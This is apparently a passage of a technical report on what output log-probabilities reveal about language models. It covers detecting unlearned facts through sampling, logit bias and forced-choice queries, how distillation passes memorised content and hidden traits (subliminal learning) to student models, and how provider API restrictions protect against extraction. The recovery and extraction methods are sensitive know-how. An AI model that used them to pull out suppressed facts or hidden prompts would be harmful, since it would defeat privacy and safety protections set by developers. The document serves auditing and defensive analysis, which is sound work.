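When an API returns only text, the detection limit is the log-probability at which the answer has a 50% chance of appearing at least once in the user's samples. A user can find a token's score with logit bias only if they can also turn off random sampling.

A user at any level of API access can detect an under-suppressed answer such as Cairo in model A, at −1.10 nats. Over-suppression is harder to detect. Kaleem's GPT-2 averages are −9 nats in the retrained reference and −28 or less in the unlearned models. Both are too low for a typical top-20 list, so a user with only that list couldn't distinguish the unlearned models from the reference. A user who can set logit bias could, because both scores are well within 100 nats of the top token, as are the scores of around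 −70 nats that Kaleem measured on Qwen3.

The user would still need candidate cities and other people to compare against. Measuring all 12 of Kaleem's cities for one forgotten person and for ten people the model never learned about would take about 1,320 requests, at ten per measurement. This would be affordable, but no one has tested whether the forgotten city would stand out.

The scoring endpoint's advantage over sampling grows with the length of the answer. If an answer has ten tokens and each has a probability of 50% given the previous ones, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.1%, or −6.9 nats. A user who can see only sampled text would need about 700 samples for an even chance of seeing it. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) obtains such a probability with a single query by adding up the tokens' log-probabilities, then calculates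 how many samples an attacker would need. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) does the same for whole passages in one pass through the model, without generating any text. Both methods start from a known text, so they can only test answers the user already suspects.

With refusal-trained models, a user might not need to read the scores. A bias against common refusal openings might work like the supplied openings that Qi and colleagues tested, since both change how the reply begins. But the bias would apply throughout the reply and could make the text worse.

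No kind of access in the table, not even full logits, reveals an answer whose score matches that of the retrained reference.

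## What a student model learns from soft labels

One model's probabilities can also serve as training data for another. In this process, called distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. Developers use it to make small, cheap models that perform almost as well as large ones. If a developer has suppressed something in the teacher, the student might still learn it from the teacher's probabilities, perhaps even from those of tokens too unlikely for the teacher to write.

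### The distillation loss and temperature

A hard label tells the student only which token the teacher chose, such as "Paris". A soft label gives the teacher's whole distribution. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, use the standard loss for soft labels, which they credit to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean. At each position in a text, training reduces the KL divergence between the two models' distributions:

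loss = *T*² Σᵢ *P*ᵢ log(*P*ᵢ / *Q*ᵢ)

*P* and *Q* are the teacher's and the student's probabilities after every logit is divided by the temperature *T*. A high temperature flattens both distributions, so unlikely tokens count for more. The table shows the soft labels that model B from the Voss example would supply.

| | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 | *T* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 60.7% | 41.7% | 19.4% |
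| Rome | 22.3% | 25.3% | 18.4% |
| Oslo | 13.5% | 19.7% | 18.0% |
| "the" | 3.0% | 9.3% | 16.7% |
| "seven" | 0.4% | 3.4% | 15.1% |
| Cairo | 0.0075% | 0.46% | 12.4% |

The derivative of the loss with respect to the student's logit for token *i* is *T*(*Q*ᵢ − *P*ᵢ). Suppose a student already matches model B except that its logit for Cairo is −8 instead of −6. At *T* = 1, the gradient for that logit has a magnitude of about 0.00006, so training barely corrects the error. At *T* = 20, the magnitude is 0.21, about 3,200 times larger. Training at either temperature therefore teaches the student that Cairo is very unlikely, but training at *T* = 20 also teaches it how unlikely.

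Hinton and his co-authors used the term "dark knowledge" for what soft labels convey beyond the right answer. Much of it may be general structure. For example, Model B's labels show that Rome and Oslo are better guesses for a birthplace than "seven". An isolated fact the teacher has memorised has no such structure, so it is less obvious that soft labels about other things could convey it.

### Recovering examples the student never saw

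Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) tested this in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* with random inputs and random labels, which a teacher can only memorise. They gave the student soft labels for some of the memorised examples and tested it on the rest. Hard labels cannot help the student on those remaining examples, because the random labels are independent of one another.

In their simplest case, with two classes, the teacher is a list of *d* weights, and its logit for an input is the weighted sum of the input's *d* numbers. A soft label reveals that logit, so each one gives the student a linear equation in the *d* unknown weights. If the teacher memorised *n* examples and the student sees a share ρ of them, the student can solve for all the weights once

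ρ*n* ≥ *d*

A teacher of this kind with *d* weights can memorise up to about 2*d* random labels. One with 1,000 weights could memorise labels for 1,500 examples, and a student given soft labels for 1,000 of those examples could work out the other 500 labels. Finlayson and colleagues used the same kind of algebra to calculate hidden logits from a few thousand known ones. With *d* = 1,600 and ρ = 0.8, the formula gives a threshold of *n*/*d* = 1.25. In the experiment, accuracy on the held-out examples reached 99% at about 1.26. Students still did better than chance somewhat below the threshold.

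More classes make recovery easier relative to what the teacher can memorise. The teacher's capacity grows with the number of classes, but the number of examples the student needs hardly does, because a soft label over 100 classes gives about 100 equations. In networks with one hidden layer, Behrens and Zdeborová found that students could memorise the soft labels and get stuck at partial recovery. When there were enough labels to determine the teacher, accuracy on both the shown and the held-out examples could jump to 100% partway through training.

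The experiment most similar to language modelling used GPT-2 with an added classifier. The teacher memorised 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each assigned one of 1,000 classes at random. Students trained on the teacher's soft labels for 20%, 50% and 80% of the sequences correctly classified 21%, 52% and 65% of the remaining sequences. Random guessing would get 0.1% right. The teacher and students all started from a pretrained GPT-2, and a shared starting point can itself help a student pick up what its teacher has learned.

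All the GPT-2 students trained at a temperature of 20. Behrens and Zdeborová tested the effect of temperature using addition modulo 113, in which a sum starts again from zero when it reaches 113. They trained small transformers on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, stopped some of them before they had learned the rule, and used these as teachers. At *T* = 10, students correctly answered sums that the teacher had memorised but that were held out of the student's own training, in some cases all of them. On sums that the teacher had never seen, they did no better than the teacher. At *T* = 0.1, where soft labels are nearly hard, the teacher made no difference, and students with enough examples learned the rule that their teacher had missed. A high temperature thus makes the student copy the teacher, including its failure to learn the rule.

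Behrens and Zdeborová ran two further tests to find which parts of a soft label carry the information, using one-hidden-layer networks with 100 classes. When they removed every training example of one class but left its entry in the other soft labels, students still recognised held-out examples of that class. When they kept the examples but set the class's entry to zero in the other labels, students mostly failed on that class. Setting only the smallest entry of every label to zero also hurt recovery badly in cases where the student would otherwise have matched the teacher. They suggest that lists of only the top *k* probabilities may therefore not transmit memorised information.

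This is the most direct evidence that the tail matters, but the test is flawed because a zero trains the student to treat the class as impossible instead of just withholding the entry. At a temperature of 20, that can be a large error. Some of the damage may therefore come from these false values and not from missing information. Leaving the entry out of the loss for both teacher and student would separate the two effects.

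### Distilling an unlearned teacher

An unlearned teacher may hold the right answer only in its weights, whereas a memorising teacher still gives it when asked. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a student inherits such hidden content, using two small models they had trained from scratch. A 100-million-parameter model was trained on equal amounts of English and Korean and was to forget Korean. A 300-million-parameter model had learned arithmetic and was to forget multiplication and division. The researchers also built a retrained reference for each model.

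They first asked what would happen if unlearning matched the reference's outputs perfectly. They trained two students on the reference's soft labels, covering both the material to keep and the material to forget. One student started as the model that knew everything, and the other started from random weights. The distillation loss of both fell almost to zero, so their distributions were nearly the same as the reference's. They then fine-tuned all three models on the forgotten material for 500 steps, trying ten learning rates and keeping whichever recovered the most. The student that had started with the knowledge relearned it much faster than the other two models, which relearned at about the same rate.

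Subtracting 6 from Cairo's logit was an artificial way to make a model's output match the reference while the fact stayed in its weights. Lee and colleagues got the same result through ordinary training, across whole subjects.

Next, they replaced the reference with teachers that had gone through real unlearning, by gradient difference, RMU or maximum entropy, which pushes the distribution on forget data towards uniform. They distilled each teacher into a randomly initialised student of the same design, using the original pretraining data, which still contained the Korean or the multiplication. The students kept the wanted abilities and relearned the unwanted ones far more slowly than their teachers did, in some cases nearly as slowly as the reference.

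Some of these teachers were severely over-suppressed. Gradient difference raised the loss on Korean from 3.5 to more than 30 nats per token. Students trained on those distributions still relearned Korean slowly, so the extreme scores did little to help them. The listed settings do not include a temperature, though, and at *T* = 1 the loss gives almost no weight to such unlikely tokens. Lee and colleagues measured only relearning and did not check whether the students had copied the abnormally low scores, which could still reveal that the teacher had gone through unlearning.

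On arithmetic, distillation helped least when the teacher was trained with RMU. The original model solved about 87% of problems, both in addition and subtraction and in multiplication and division. The maximum-entropy teacher still solved 80% of additions and subtractions but only 1.3% of multiplications and divisions, while the RMU teacher solved 62% and 6.8%. The RMU teacher's student resisted relearning better than its teacher but less well than the other students. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the teacher's poorer balance between keeping some skills and forgetting others. The student may have been less resistant than the others partly because its teacher still gave some correct products, which it could learn.

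### A cheaper version: UNDO

Training a student from random weights costs about as much as pretraining. Lee and colleagues therefore propose UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which starts the student as a damaged copy of the unlearned teacher:

θ(student) = (1 − α) θ(teacher) + αβ*N*

θ stands for the weights, and *N* is random noise of the kind developers use to initialise a new network. The setting α, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the teacher to discard, and β scales the noise. With α = 0 the student is an exact copy of the teacher, and with α = β = 1 it is a new random network. Distillation then restores the performance the student lost. In the main tests, it continued until the student had regained 95% of the teacher's performance on retained material or had gone through the pretraining data once.

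Larger values of α made the model more resistant to relearning but slower to repair. For Korean, resistance grew roughly in line with the computation spent, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. For arithmetic, α had to be at least 0.55. The value of β mattered much less, and shrinking the weights without adding noise could also work. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

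On WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions the gains were smaller. Lee and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B with α = 0.25 and no noise, and tried several relearning attacks. UNDO made both RMU and maximum-entropy unlearning harder to reverse, but MMLU accuracy fell from 55% to 49%, and other methods designed to resist relearning achieved a similar trade-off. With α = 0.6, which worked well on the small models, MMLU accuracy ended at 25%, no better than guessing. They blame too little distillation, since they used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of what Google used to pretrain the model. This is plausible, but confirming it would take a test with more data.

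### What the teacher expresses and what it only stores

Behrens and Zdeborová found that students learn memorised content they never saw, while Lee and colleagues found that students do not pick up content hidden in the teacher. These results are consistent if a student copies the teacher's function, meaning the output the teacher would give for every possible input. A memorising teacher gives the right labels for the examples held out from the student, so those labels are part of its function. An unlearned teacher gives wrong or uninformative answers about the forgotten material, and a fresh student can match those answers without storing the right ones.

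In the Voss example, a student of model A would learn to give Cairo a probability of about 33%, so it would inherit the leak. A student of model B would learn that Cairo is nearly impossible and, at a high temperature, would also copy Cairo's suspiciously low score. But if the teacher were the model with 6 subtracted from Cairo's logit, a fresh student trained on that prompt would learn nothing about Voss's birthplace.

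A function covers every prompt, however, including ones the developer did not test. Yang and Yeung found that most of the unlearned models they probed with reworded questions still held the facts. If the distillation data included such rewordings, the student would learn the answers from them. The results on held-out examples suggest that it might learn some of the answers even without seeing the rewordings. Lee and colleagues used broad subjects and trained their students on plenty of text about them, so their experiments do not show how well distillation removes a single fact that the teacher outputs only when a question is worded unusually.

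### Memorised passages under soft and hard labels

Students pick up little of the ordinary text their teachers have memorised. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 12B on a million web passages to make a teacher, then distilled it into Pythia 1.4B on the same passages at temperature *T* = 2. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of Pythia 1.4B directly on the passages. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given the passage's first 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly under greedy decoding.

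They also trained a student on hard labels. The teacher continued each passage from its first 50 tokens using greedy decoding, and they trained the student on the resulting text. The last column counts passages that the teacher had memorised but the directly trained small model had not.

| Model | Passages memorised | Teacher-only passages |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher (12B) | 0.33% | 1,955 |
| Small model trained directly | 0.17% | 0 |
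| Student with soft labels | 0.07% | 18 |
| Student with hard labels | 0.07% | 50 |

Both students memorised less than half as much as the model trained directly. But the student with hard labels inherited 50 of the teacher-only passages and the student with soft labels only 18, a ratio the paper gives as 2.7. Both counts are small for a million passages, so the exact ratio means little, but the direction is easy to explain. When the teacher has memorised a passage, its greedy continuation is that passage, and the hard-label student trains on a copy of it as if every token were certain. With soft labels, a small student that cannot match the teacher's confidence can learn a flatter distribution.

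Withholding the teacher's probabilities therefore does not stop memorised text from reaching a student. If the teacher produces the text under greedy decoding, the student can learn it from that output without seeing the probabilities of less likely tokens.

Another of their experiments resembles the one by Behrens and Zdeborová. They removed the 706 passages that the soft-label student had memorised from the distillation data, but kept the teacher that had trained on them. A new student trained on soft labels for the remaining text memorised only four passages, none of them among the 706, though the teacher could recite nearly all of those. This test was much harder than naming one of 1,000 classes, because a single wrong token among 50 counts as a failure, and a temperature of 2 gives the tail little weight. A student might have become somewhat more likely to produce a passage without reciting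 it. Even so, the large recoveries from random data do not seem to carry over easily to long passages of ordinary text.

Temperature also had the opposite effect in this study, where higher values reduced memorisation. The two findings are compatible. Here the student trains on the passages themselves, and a high temperature lowers the probability the labels give to the correct next token. A student that has to infer labels it never saw depends on the small probabilities, which a high temperature raises. Borkar and colleagues note that a 2023 study of membership tests by Jagielski and colleagues found lower temperatures safer. No single temperature appears to be best against every kind of leak.

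### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A teacher's outputs can also change a student in ways unrelated to their apparent content, an effect that Cloud and colleagues named subliminal learning in 2025. In their best-known example, a language model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second copy of the same model, fine-tuned on those numbers, came to prefer owls too. Filtering a suppressed answer out of the training data might therefore not keep the student from learning it. Two studies from 2026 suggest different answers to whether the effect requires the teacher's probabilities.

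In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) trained teachers to favour a single token, such as "seven". Students then learned from the teacher's distributions on random text, with the favoured token left out of the loss. In Pythia 410M, the student's probability for that token on neutral prompts still rose from about 0.007% to about 50%. When Madl reduced the labels to the teacher's top token, the student's average probability for the favoured token across six such preferences was 51%, compared with 55% for soft labels.

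The preference passed through similar tokens. The output matrix has nearly parallel rows for "seven", "eight", "nine" and "six", so a student that learns to raise the probabilities of the other numbers also raises that of "seven". When Madl also excluded the 100 tokens most similar to the favoured one from the loss, the favoured token's probability fell from 0.49 to 0.03. Excluding 100 random tokens of similar frequency made no difference. Changing the favoured token's row so that it no longer overlapped with those of similar tokens almost eliminated the effect.

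A student can therefore learn a preference of this kind without the tail, even through an API that returns only text. Removing the one sensitive word from the labels would not prevent this either. However, Madl's teachers made a token more likely, so the experiments don't show whether an over-suppressed token's low score can also pass to a student through its neighbours.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found a case where the probabilities did matter. They taught a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, an arbitrary task that could not have been in its pretraining data. This teacher model then continued lists of words and answered general instructions. The researchers removed all digits and anything else related to the task from its responses, and trained students on what remained. They measured success by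 *R*², the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the predictions explain. They also tested whether students could learn to count letters and to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name.

| Ability | Teacher | Student trained on top-32 probabilities | Student trained on sampled tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the random network (*R*²) | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
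| Counting letters | 95.2% | not reported | 59.8% |
| French after a female name | 95.5% | 23.5% | up to 17.0% |

A simple linear formula fitted to the network's inputs and outputs scores 0.27, so a student that scored 0.38 had learned part of the more complicated pattern. Two other random networks gave similar but weaker results. The student trained on sampled tokens learned only the format of the answers, four whole numbers separated by commas.

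Students did learn the other abilities from text. Letter counting rose from 27.3% in the original model to 59.8%, perhaps because the model already had some skill at it. The French rule could also be learned from sampled number sequences, but this took 4.5 million of them, 50 times as many as with probabilities. This comparison is rough because the teacher was also different. A sampled token is a single draw from the distribution that a soft label gives in full, so a student needs many samples to get the same information. The failure on the random network may therefore be due to too little data rather than a limit on what a student can learn from text.

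Even where probabilities made the difference, Dubiński and colleagues used only the 32 most likely tokens at each position. Their result shows that the relative probabilities of these tokens carry information that sampled text conveys slowly or not at all, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of the hundreds of thousands of less likely tokens. The main evidence on those is still the test in which Behrens and Zdeborová set the smallest entries to zero.

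### A student that starts where its teacher started

Lee and colleagues distilled into students with new random weights. Subliminal learning suggests that a student with the same initial weights as its teacher might behave differently. The original experiment with images showed this, and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) repeated it 100 times. Teacher and student were small networks with identical starting weights and 13 outputs, ten for the digits 0 to 9 and three with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student then learned to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise. The student recognised 55% of handwritten digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing, although it had seen no digits or digit labels in training.

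The reason lies in the weights. Suppose that training moved the teacher's weights from the shared starting point by Δ. For a small Δ, its outputs change by about *J*Δ, where *J* contains the derivative of each output with respect to each weight. If the student reduces the squared difference between the outputs, its first step points along *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The inner product of that step with Δ is

Δᵀ*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = ‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0

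So the step moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them, whatever the outputs are about. Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind for a single step. Kitkana and Arora found that the effect was weak but persistent over a whole training run. In 78% of cases, the distillation step pointed slightly in the direction that improves digit recognition. When they removed that component from each step, the student matched the meaningless outputs just as well, but its digit accuracy fell to 10%.

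Researchers disagree about how far this transfer depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports that a shared start was strictly required in controlled experiments. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) finds that transfer between language models succeeds mainly when they share a start, and attributes it to the student learning to add one fixed direction to its hidden states. Dubiński and colleagues tried to pass letter counting from Qwen to a Nemotron model, but it did not transfer. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models that differ in initial weights, pretraining data, size and architecture. Madl also passed token preferences at full strength from Pythia to a separately pretrained model, which worked because separately trained models tend to arrange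 similar words in similar ways. Some traits seem to transfer through this common arrangement, and others only through matching weights.

Content that survives only in an unlearned teacher's weights could presumably pass only to a student that started from the same weights as the teacher, because no output expresses it. The digit experiment does not settle whether it would pass even then, because that teacher still recognised digits when tested on them. The algebra does not settle it either, because it assumes a small Δ and pretraining moves the weights a long way.

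No one seems to have published a test of a fresh student that shares its initial weights with an unlearned teacher. UNDO comes closest. Its students start as damaged copies of the teacher, and those that kept more of the teacher's weights relearned faster. Because they received those weights directly, the result does not show what distillation alone would pass on. A test with shared initial weights matters in practice because developers often start a student from weights derived from its teacher. Lee and colleagues, who already have most of what the test requires, could train the 100-million-parameter model from saved random weights, make it forget Korean, and distil it into two students, one starting from the saved weights and the other from new random weights. If the student with the saved weights relearned Korean faster, the teacher's hidden knowledge of Korean would have passed to it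 through outputs that do not express that knowledge.

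## Policies for disclosing output probabilities

OpenAI's newest models do not return log-probabilities, and Google's newest models appear not to either. As of late 2026, log-probabilities are available mainly from older models, a few smaller models with reasoning switched off, and hosts of open-weight models.

### What providers return in late 2026

OpenAI still documents log-probabilities for its two main interfaces, Chat Completions (*Create chat completion*) and the newer Responses API (*Create a model response*). Both offer them for up to 20 tokens at each position, but not every model supports the setting. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra without log-probabilities on 3 September 2026 (*Changelog*, 2026), and it tells developers to leave the setting out for both GPT-6.2 models (*Using GPT-6.2*).

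A reasoning model writes hidden working before its answer, and developers choose how much effort it spends on this. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the log-probability settings unless the effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't accept that value, but GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so those two should still return log-probabilities with reasoning off.

Support for log probabilities has been inconsistent across GPT-5 models. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users report that requests to the original GPT-5 models failed with the message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". GPT-5.1 returned five alternative tokens, while GPT-5.2 failed with a server error whenever a user asked for two or more.

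Google launched log-probabilities on Vertex AI, its cloud platform for developers, in July 2025. The announcement, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), gives a range of 1 to 20 alternatives per token, as does Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*. Google Cloud warns that the available settings may differ by model.

The evidence on the newest Gemini models comes from users. In August 2026, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that neither model returned log-probabilities through either of Google's interfaces, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Someone replied that this was "WAI" (working as intended) and that the API no longer returns them for 3.X models, but gave no reason. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user says that preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro returned log-probabilities until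 the API began rejecting requests for them. Users in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* reported a similar change in the 2.5 series and found no announcement.

Anthropic runs an interface that lets developers send requests written for OpenAI's software to Claude models. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the interface ignores requests for log-probabilities and any logit bias without raising an error, and the log-probability field in its replies is always empty.

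Hosts of open-weight models offer more access to output probabilities. Weights & Biases, a platform for AI developers, has fields for log-probabilities, top tokens and logit bias in its chat request format. LangChain, a library that connects programs to models, lets users set how many top tokens the hosts Together and Fireworks should list at each step.

Hugging Face's TGI server can return the log-probability of every token in the prompt if the operator enables this at launch, as a user explains in *Add scores output from TGI*. The server then works as a scoring endpoint. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can read every logit, so API rules don't protect suppressed content in those models.

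### What a user can still measure from text

Providers also control the sampling settings, which affect how much a user can learn from text alone. Claude 4.7 and later models, for example, accept only a top-p of 0.99 and reject any temperature below 1 through the OpenAI-compatible interface. In model B, Paris, Rome, Oslo and "the" add up to 99.5%, so a top-p of 0.99 excludes Cairo, no matter how many samples the user draws. A token with a probability above 1% is never cut off, so this rule has no effect on model A.

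Fixed settings also interfere with using logit bias to find a token's score. The ten-request search that Morris and colleagues published needs a temperature of 0, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 don't accept a custom temperature. Even for models that do, a user reports in *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens* that OpenAI's logit bias silently stops working when a request also sets the temperature or top-p.

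A slower method needs only a bias and the default settings. Suppose a user adds 10 to Cairo's logit in model B and requests 100 replies, of which 62 begin with "Cairo". The natural logarithm of the odds, 62 to 38, is 0.49, and subtracting the bias gives −9.51, very close to Cairo's true log-probability of −9.50. The standard error with 100 replies is about 0.2 nats. OpenAI's Chat Completions interface returns up to 128 replies per request, so one request is enough once the user has found a suitable bias.

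This method may not work on reasoning models. OpenAI doesn't list logit bias among the settings that GPT-6.2 rejects, but it warns that support can vary by model, and the Responses API has no logit bias setting. The model's hidden reasoning also differs from one reply to the next, so the result would be an average over many different contexts.

Another possible method, which needs neither log-probabilities nor logit bias, is to restrict the model's reply to a fixed list of options. OpenAI calls this feature Structured Outputs, and Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface also accepts such lists. A user could offer only Oslo and Cairo as Voss's birthplace. If the API enforces the list by blocking all other tokens, the probability of Cairo depends only on the gap between the two cities' logits. The model that never learned the fact would choose Cairo 38% of the time, and model B would choose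 it about once in 1,800 tries.

A hundred forced choices would therefore separate these two models almost perfectly. A user without a retrained reference could instead ask the model the same forced-choice questions about people it never learned about. If this works, users can partly detect over-suppression even through an API that returns only text. But this calculation still needs to be tested. A model may answer differently when the prompt lists the options, and a reasoning model may reason its way to one of them.

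### Theft, distillation and suppressed content

OpenAI gives no reason for leaving log-probabilities out of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2. Attacks that researchers disclosed in 2024 could reveal a model's output matrix and hidden size, so OpenAI stopped logit bias from changing the log-probabilities it returned.

Security advice has the same focus. OWASP, a non-profit security organisation, publishes a list of ten risks for applications built on language models. One entry, *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* (2025), recommends that providers "restrict or obfuscate" logit bias and log-probabilities. The entry covers denial of service, excessive bills, model extraction, and the use of a model's output to train a copy. It does not give the exposure of suppressed content as a reason, and the list has a separate entry for the disclosure of sensitive information.

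A provider that follows this advice protects suppressed answers only as a side effect, and less well than it protects the output matrix, because checking one suspected answer takes far fewer requests than recovering the matrix.

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Whether the alleged distillation used log-probabilities depends partly on which models were distilled. Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface returns none, and users report that the original GPT-5 models did not provide them either. Anyone who distilled those models through those interfaces had only text to work with. From some older OpenAI and Google models, they could also have collected log-probabilities for the 20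 most likely tokens at each position.

If text alone was enough for distillation, withholding log-probabilities does little to prevent it. The French-rule experiments by Dubiński and colleagues suggest that withholding them may still make distillation more expensive.

A student model trained on a teacher model's text can still learn passages the teacher memorised. It has much less chance to learn that the teacher gives a suppressed answer a suspiciously low probability, because the teacher almost never outputs that answer.

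### Comparing the restrictions

Rounding does little to prevent the most important leaks. If an API rounds every log-probability to the nearest whole nat, Paris at −0.90 and Cairo at −1.10 in model A both become −1, so a user still sees Cairo among the likely answers. In model B, a bias of 10 puts Cairo 1 nat above Paris, and rounding preserves this gap. Subtracting the bias then correctly places Cairo 9 nats below Paris.

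The same rounding would also prevent an ordinary use of log-probabilities. Dong suggests that a developer could accept a classification only if the model gives it a probability of at least 90%, which is a log-probability of −0.11. The chosen label in Dong's example has a log-probability of −0.02. Both numbers round to 0, so the developer could no longer apply the threshold.

Another weakness of random noise is that a user can average it away. If each response contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 nat, the average of 100 responses has a standard error of 0.1 nats. A provider could add the same noise to identical requests, but the user could then vary the wording slightly. Noise would protect the output matrix better, because recovering the matrix depends on small numerical differences across thousands of responses.

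Query limits also protect the matrix better than they protect a single answer. *Get logprobs at output token level* describes a Gemini 1.5 Flash user who reached Google's daily limit on requests with log-probabilities after three calls. At that rate nobody could collect the millions of responses that the matrix requires, but one response is enough to reveal Cairo in model A. Requests made to count how often a biased token appears would not count against this limit, because they don't ask for log-probabilities.

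A limit on all requests would also restrict sampling, but with diminishing effect. Cutting the allowance from 1,000 samples to 100 raises the detection limit by only 2.3 nats, from about −7.3 to −5.0.

The table compares five restrictions. The first two columns describe an API without logit bias. The other three each add one restriction to an API that returns 20 log-probabilities and lets a logit bias change them. "M" marks cells based on measurement, and "R" marks cells based on reasoning from the earlier results.

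| Leak | Text only | Top-20 list | Rounding or noise | Log-probabilities computed before bias | Query limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer that is still likely | Open (M) | Open (R) | Open (R) | Open (R) | Open (R) |
| Answer pushed far down | Mostly closed (R) | Mostly closed (R) | Open (R) | Harder (R) | Open if the user suspects the answer (R) |
| Deleted text, from two model versions | Harder (R) | Harder (M) | Harder (R) | Harder (R) | Harder (R) |
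| Hidden prompt | Harder (M) | Harder (M) | Harder (R) | Harder (R) | Harder (R) |
| Output matrix | No known attack (R) | No known attack (R) | Harder (R) | Harder (M) | Mostly closed (R) |
| Content that a student model copies | Open (M) | Open (M) | Open (R) | Open (R) | Harder (R) |

The measured cells draw on very different experiments. For text only, Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled forgotten answers from unlearned models, Nazir and colleagues compared prompt recovery with and without probabilities, and Borkar and colleagues found memorised passages in a student model trained on text. For short lists, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues recovered fewer phrases as the list shrank, and Dubiński and colleagues transferred abilities using 32 probabilities per position. The prompt-recovery result for short lists comes from a less certain test by Morris and colleagues, and the remaining measured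 cell comes from request counts by Carlini and colleagues.

The second row, which covers over-suppressed answers, contains no measurements. Its entries follow from the arithmetic of sampling and logit bias, and from the assumption that a user could recognise the forgotten answer by its low score.

Removing logit bias is the most effective change for that row, and returning log-probabilities computed before the bias is applied is only a partial substitute. A provider that offered neither logit bias nor a scoring endpoint could return a top-20 list and still hide most over-suppressed answers. The list would make under-suppressed answers quicker to find, but users can already find many of those by sampling.

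### Benefits of disclosure

Dong's launch post gives several uses for log-probabilities. In one example, a model labels a restaurant review "Neutral" with a log-probability of −0.02, compared with −4.82 for "Positive" and −5.63 for "Negative". A program can accept this answer automatically and send cases where the log-probabilities are closer together to a person. Other programs can use the top tokens for autocomplete suggestions, or average the log-probabilities of an answer to judge how well the retrieved documents support it.

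Developers can approximate the first use by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, but this costs more. If an answer's true probability is 90%, its share of 100 replies has a standard error of 3 percentage points, whereas one log-probability gives the value directly.

The probability of a token is not the probability that the answer is correct. Dong calls log-probabilities "a direct measure of the model's confidence", but a model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer. A developer who wants a 90% threshold to mean 90% accuracy has to check the model's calibration by comparing the probabilities it assigns with how often it is right on examples with known answers.

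The returned probabilities may also differ from those the model samples from. A user in *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens* reports that OpenAI omits special tokens, such as the one that starts a function call, and rescales the rest. If an omitted token had a 30% chance, rescaling would raise every other log-probability by 0.36 nats. This could push some tokens over a fixed threshold, but the differences between ordinary tokens' log-probabilities would stay the same, so comparisons between cities would still be valid.

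Log-probabilities also help users notice when a provider changes a model. OpenAI's chat interface has a "system fingerprint" field that identifies the configuration behind each reply, but OpenAI now marks it as deprecated. The method of Chauvin and colleagues could replace it. If a model returns only text, users would have to compare written replies instead, which is less sensitive.

Of the uses for log-probabilities, auditing unlearning is the most closely tied to suppressed content. An auditor can find an answer that wasn't suppressed enough by sampling the model's outputs. But without log-probabilities, the auditor could hardly tell whether the developer had removed the information or only made the answer too unlikely to appear in the samples, unless forced-choice questions turn out to work.

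If providers disclosed output probabilities to everyone, people trying to recover a fact the model was trained to forget could use them too. An auditor usually knows the fact already and needs only the probabilities the model assigns to it and to comparable facts. An attacker has to find the fact among many candidates, and a complete distribution is far more useful for this than individual probabilities. A provider could therefore give auditors what they need without publishing full distributions.

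Another objection is that an auditor can't tell from log-probabilities whether the information is gone, because a model can pass output tests while still holding the facts, as Yang and Yeung showed. This limits what the auditor can conclude from a normal score, but a score that is abnormally low only on the facts the model was meant to forget is still evidence of suppression.

### Fuller access for vetted auditors

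OpenAI's changelog describes two programmes that give approved users extra access. GPT-6 Rosalind is a model for life sciences research that only approved organisations can use, and Daybreak is a security programme with two levels of access. Both concern what a model will do, such as reproducing a software vulnerability in an authorised test, and neither is described as offering log-probabilities. But the Responses API already has a field for the access programme that applies to a request, so OpenAI could plausibly use it to offer approved accounts a fuller set of probabilities.

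A scoring endpoint would be the most useful addition for auditing over-suppression. With 100 requests, an auditor could score 50 forgotten facts and 50 comparable facts that the model never learned. Log-probabilities for only the tokens the model writes would not be enough, because the model doesn't write over-suppressed answers.

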